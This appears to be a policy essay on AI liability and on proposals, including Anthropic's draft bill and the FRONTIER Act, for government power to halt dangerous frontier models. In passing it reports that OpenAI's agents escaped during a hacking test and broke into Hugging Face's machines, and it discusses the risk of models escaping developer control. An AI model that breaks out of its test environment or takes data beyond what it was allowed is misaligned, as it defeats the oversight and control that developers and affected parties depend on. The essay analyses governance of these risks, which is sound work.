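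Victims can already sue under ordinary law. In a negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some defective products and unusually dangerous activities, they don't have to prove carelessness. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, filed in June 2026, uses both theories along with misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's suit and those brought by at least eight other states concern harm from ChatGPT, so they may not settle who pays when an agent escapes from a test.

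Published frameworks could make negligence easier to prove. If most companies monitor their hacking tests and one doesn't, a jury can see what reasonable care looks like. Over time, courts might also treat the White House accord as a statement of normal practice that applies even to companies that never signed it.

Following the industry's normal practice might still not be enough to avoid liability. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A judge who took the same view of AI could find that all the companies should have monitored their tests, whatever their frameworks required.

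Some cases will be easier to prove than others. OpenAI's logs show which agents entered Hugging Face's machines and what they took. But if a criminal uses a model to help attack a hospital, the hospital would have to identify the model and show that the attack depended on it. The company would blame the criminal, often with some justification.

Liability also works less well as the possible damage grows. If a $200 million precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $300 billion disaster, it would be worth buying, because it would prevent $300 million in expected damage. But a company that can pay at most $131 billion, about what Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, would expect to lose only $131 million, so on financial grounds alone it would skip the precaution.

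A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring insurance or a shared industry fund, as the United States does for nuclear power. Reactor owners there must carry private insurance and contribute to a common pool if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers. A similar rule for AI would give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards. Setting the contributions would be difficult because nobody has good figures for how likely the worst AI accidents are.

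## Who should have the power to order a stop?

No authority in the United States or Europe has a clear legal power to stop a frontier AI company from training a dangerous model it hasn't released. Two proposals in Washington would give the Commerce Secretary that power. They differ mainly on whether a judge must approve a stop beforehand or can only review it afterward. The best arrangement would probably let Commerce order a short stop at once, give the company a court hearing within days, and let states ask for stops too.

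### Release, internal use and training

Blocking a release keeps a model away from customers, some of whom may be malicious, but it doesn't stop the employees and agents already using the model inside the company. An order to halt internal use would stop them, and would also keep the company from using the model to build its successor. An order to halt training would keep the model from becoming more capable and end the practice runs in which an agent might escape. Such an order should also mention testing, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

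Governments mostly have power over releases. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But the act exempts research, and under its preamble most purely internal use doesn't count as putting a model on the market. The Commission would struggle to act against a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

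The US government's quickest tool is export control. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 because of export restrictions and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* So Washington can interrupt a release within days. But export controls cover transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They might keep a company's foreign researchers away from a model, but they are a poor way to stop Americans from training one at home.

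State attorneys general can ask a court to order a stop. In late September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval while the state's lawsuit continues. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the consumer protection law behind the request allows orders "throughout the state," and may not reach development elsewhere. Eight more states want their courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. These suits are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so a judge may think a ban on training goes too far. California is in a stronger position because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state's suit concerns the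 testing itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had privately given lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let only the Commerce Department seek a stop, and only from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause harm on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage). Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

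As Wiblin describes the rest of the procedure, the Secretary would have to sign off on the case personally, explain how and when the model could cause the harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide afresh, without deferring to the Secretary. An order would expire after 45 days, and Commerce would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode as saying that the judge would also have to consider the harm a stop would do to the developer.

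The damage threshold covers potential harm, so Commerce wouldn't have to wait for 50 casualties. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has come close to the threshold. The department would therefore have to persuade a judge that a model whose worst known incident was a break-in could soon cause far greater harm.

The leaked text would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo outside evaluation or report incidents, which would cancel most of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause lists the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by statute or court order. That clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power. Wiblin can't see why the clause is there unless the drafters meant to take that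 power away.

### Wiblin's criticism and Anthropic's answer

Wiblin's main objection is that one unwilling official could prevent any stop. If the clause on state powers took effect, California's government would have to hope the Commerce Secretary went to court, even if everyone in it believed that an unreleased model might kill the state's whole population. He finds this odd coming from a company whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. He also sees a danger in federal control, which would give power over AI companies to the people who already command the military and intelligence services.

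Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the company's June policy proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He wants a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. But he argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse.

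CNA reported that the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, while Cimino said it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. Both accounts can be right if the ban applies only to orders based on catastrophic AI risk.

Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse. After it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, the government labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court temporarily blocked both measures and found them likely unlawful, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But he accepts that someone who distrusts the executive branch might sensibly weaken its emergency powers, because those are the powers a president could most easily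 use against a company he dislikes.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace hazards because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He notes that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He adds that the government already stops first in practice, as it did in June, but in an improvised way that he believes damaged relations with allies. But he credits the draft with covering internal use, which he calls a big improvement on earlier rules.

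The draft also appears to conflict with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, the company opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that the draft is weaker than those proposals and in places weaker than existing state law.

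Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut its models down. Anthropic is also reconsidering the risk threshold, working on stricter incident reporting, and looking for ways to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. These changes would improve the draft but wouldn't answer Wiblin, because a state could require a company to be able to shut its models down but couldn't order it to do so.

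### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the writing of a rival bill. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same threshold for harm as Anthropic's draft but lets the Commerce Secretary order a stop without going to court first. The order could cover development, deployment, internal use or any part of them. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

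A stop would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. The company could ask in the first ten days for a hearing before the Secretary or an official the Secretary chose. At the hearing, the department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

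To continue the stop, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings based on current facts. Until the Secretary issued the final order, the company could not challenge the stop in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., except by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which would be much easier for the government than having to prove its case from the beginning.

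For up to 45 days, then, a company might have no ordinary way to get a judge to review the evidence. If an order covered everything Anthropic sells, those 45 days could cost it about $8 billion in revenue, based on its July to September rate. The threat of an order might be enough for a president who wanted a favor from the company. The courts protected Anthropic against the Pentagon's measures, but the FRONTIER Act would delay that protection while the company was losing sales.

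The bill has at least one possible gap, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company could argue that an order doesn't apply to a training run that hasn't yet reached that number.

#### What states would keep

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on safety disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, much as Anthropic's draft would. Federal officials who want to stop a model over imminent catastrophic risk could do so only through an order from the Secretary, but that limit doesn't apply to states. The bill doesn't list stop orders among the subjects it would bar states from regulating, and it preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers. California could therefore still ask a court to halt a model as a public nuisance. The bill would probably override a state law requiring outside approval before training, because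 it counts such approval as auditing.

That could change if Congress combined the bill with others. The bill began as part of the longer Great American AI Act, which would override state rules on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. An override covering everything a developer does before release might also end a state's power to stop training.

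In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could merge the pieces in time for a December vote. OpenAI backs the bill, which would require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

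### The proposals of November 30

In June, Amodei asked for government power to restrict dangerous deployments. The laws he proposed in his November 30 essay on recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier development would also have to cover training and internal use, since companies build their next models through both. Unlike an emergency stop, a limit on the pace of development would apply to every company all the time, including those whose models showed no sign of danger.

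An essay OpenAI published the same day proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. According to Business Standard, the reasoning is that even a system that tries to follow instructions could escape human control once people can't understand its decisions. Companies would therefore need new safeguards before their systems crossed each of a series of thresholds, and could choose those safeguards based on a model's test results and how well people can monitor it. This would prevent some emergencies, but governments would still have to choose someone to enforce the limits.

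### A 10% chance of catastrophe

Suppose a company's own tests suggest a 10% chance that an unreleased model will cause a catastrophe within a year, and the company decides to carry on.

| Rules in force | Who could stop the model | How fast | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law today | A state court, if an attorney general asks | Probably weeks or months | A breach of a general law, such as the law of public nuisance |
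| EU law today | Probably nobody, while the model stays inside the company | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft | A D.C. judge, if the Commerce Secretary asks | As fast as the Secretary can build a case and the judge can decide it | An imminent risk, how and when harm could follow, and that nothing milder would work |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | At once if there is no time for notice, otherwise after a chance to fix the problem | A preliminary case for imminent risk, then written findings within 45 days |
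| November 30 proposals | A regulator that governments have yet to choose | Unknown | That the company had broken a speed limit or crossed a threshold without the required safeguards |

Both bills define "imminent" as "present or impending," and Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. The FRONTIER Act applies those words to the risk, not the harm itself, so Commerce could argue that the 10% risk is present because the company is running it today. The company could reply that this reading makes every serious risk imminent, so the word would exclude none of them. Congress could settle the question by specifying a probability and a time period in the law.

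The one-year horizon would also make it hard for the Secretary to claim, under the FRONTIER Act, that there was no time to give notice. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to explain when the catastrophe could happen, though the tests might not support anything more exact than "within a year." Keeping the model stopped for that year would take eight renewals under Anthropic's draft, each with a new case in court, and about three under the FRONTIER Act, each with new findings by the Secretary.

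None of this helps if the test result stays inside the company. The duty to report incidents might not cover a worrying test result. The FRONTIER Act would require the licensed organizations that assess the largest developers to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule. But Commerce would hear about a test this way only if an assessor had seen it. A company that expected bad results to lead to a stop might also run fewer tests or interpret the results more favorably, which is a reason to let assessors run some tests themselves.

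### Wrongful stops and missed dangers

People with the power to stop dangerous work will sometimes stop safe work, but a rule that prevents every wrongful stop will let some dangerous models through. How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm each mistake could do. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $3.5 billion if it never recovered the extra sales it lost. On financial grounds alone, that stop would not be worthwhile to avoid a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million. For a $300 billion disaster, the same stop would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1.2%, provided it removed the risk. A sensible standard would therefore demand less certainty as the possible harm grows, and very little when the harm is human extinction.

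Besides reducing a company's sales, a wrongful stop may let a less careful rival take the lead, and politicians can threaten companies with one. But unlike a mass-casualty attack, a mistaken order can be reversed, because a court can lift it.

The number of authorities who must agree to a stop also matters. Suppose each one, deciding independently, would choose to stop a dangerous model 60% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time.

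| Who can order a stop | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 40% | 5% |
| One agency, if a judge agrees | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either of two officials, if a judge agrees | 50% | 0.5% |
| Either of two agencies alone | 16% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The second row resembles Anthropic's draft. The third adds Wiblin's amendment, which would let state attorneys general, as well as the Commerce Secretary, petition the D.C. court. The amendment lowers the share of dangerous models missed from 64% to 50%, while wrongful stops remain rare.

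The improvement would be smaller if every official relied on the same evaluator's report, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. It would be larger if officials failed to act for political reasons, because a president who wants faster AI development doesn't control California's attorney general.

In aviation, a government can ground a plane without permission from the regulator that certified it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the model's second crash in five months, China grounded the model on March 11 and the European Union did so on March 12. The US regulator, which had certified the plane and knew the manufacturer best, waited until March 13. Passengers elsewhere were safer because other governments didn't have to wait for it.

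Several authorities can also interfere with each other. If any state could halt any model, the least tolerant attorney general would set policy for the whole country, perhaps during an election campaign. Sending state requests to the D.C. court would reduce that danger, because the same judges would apply the same standard to every request. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this change and let the court review a provisional order within about ten days. A president would then have to convince a judge to keep a company shut down for more than a short time, and a Commerce Secretary's inaction would no longer be final.
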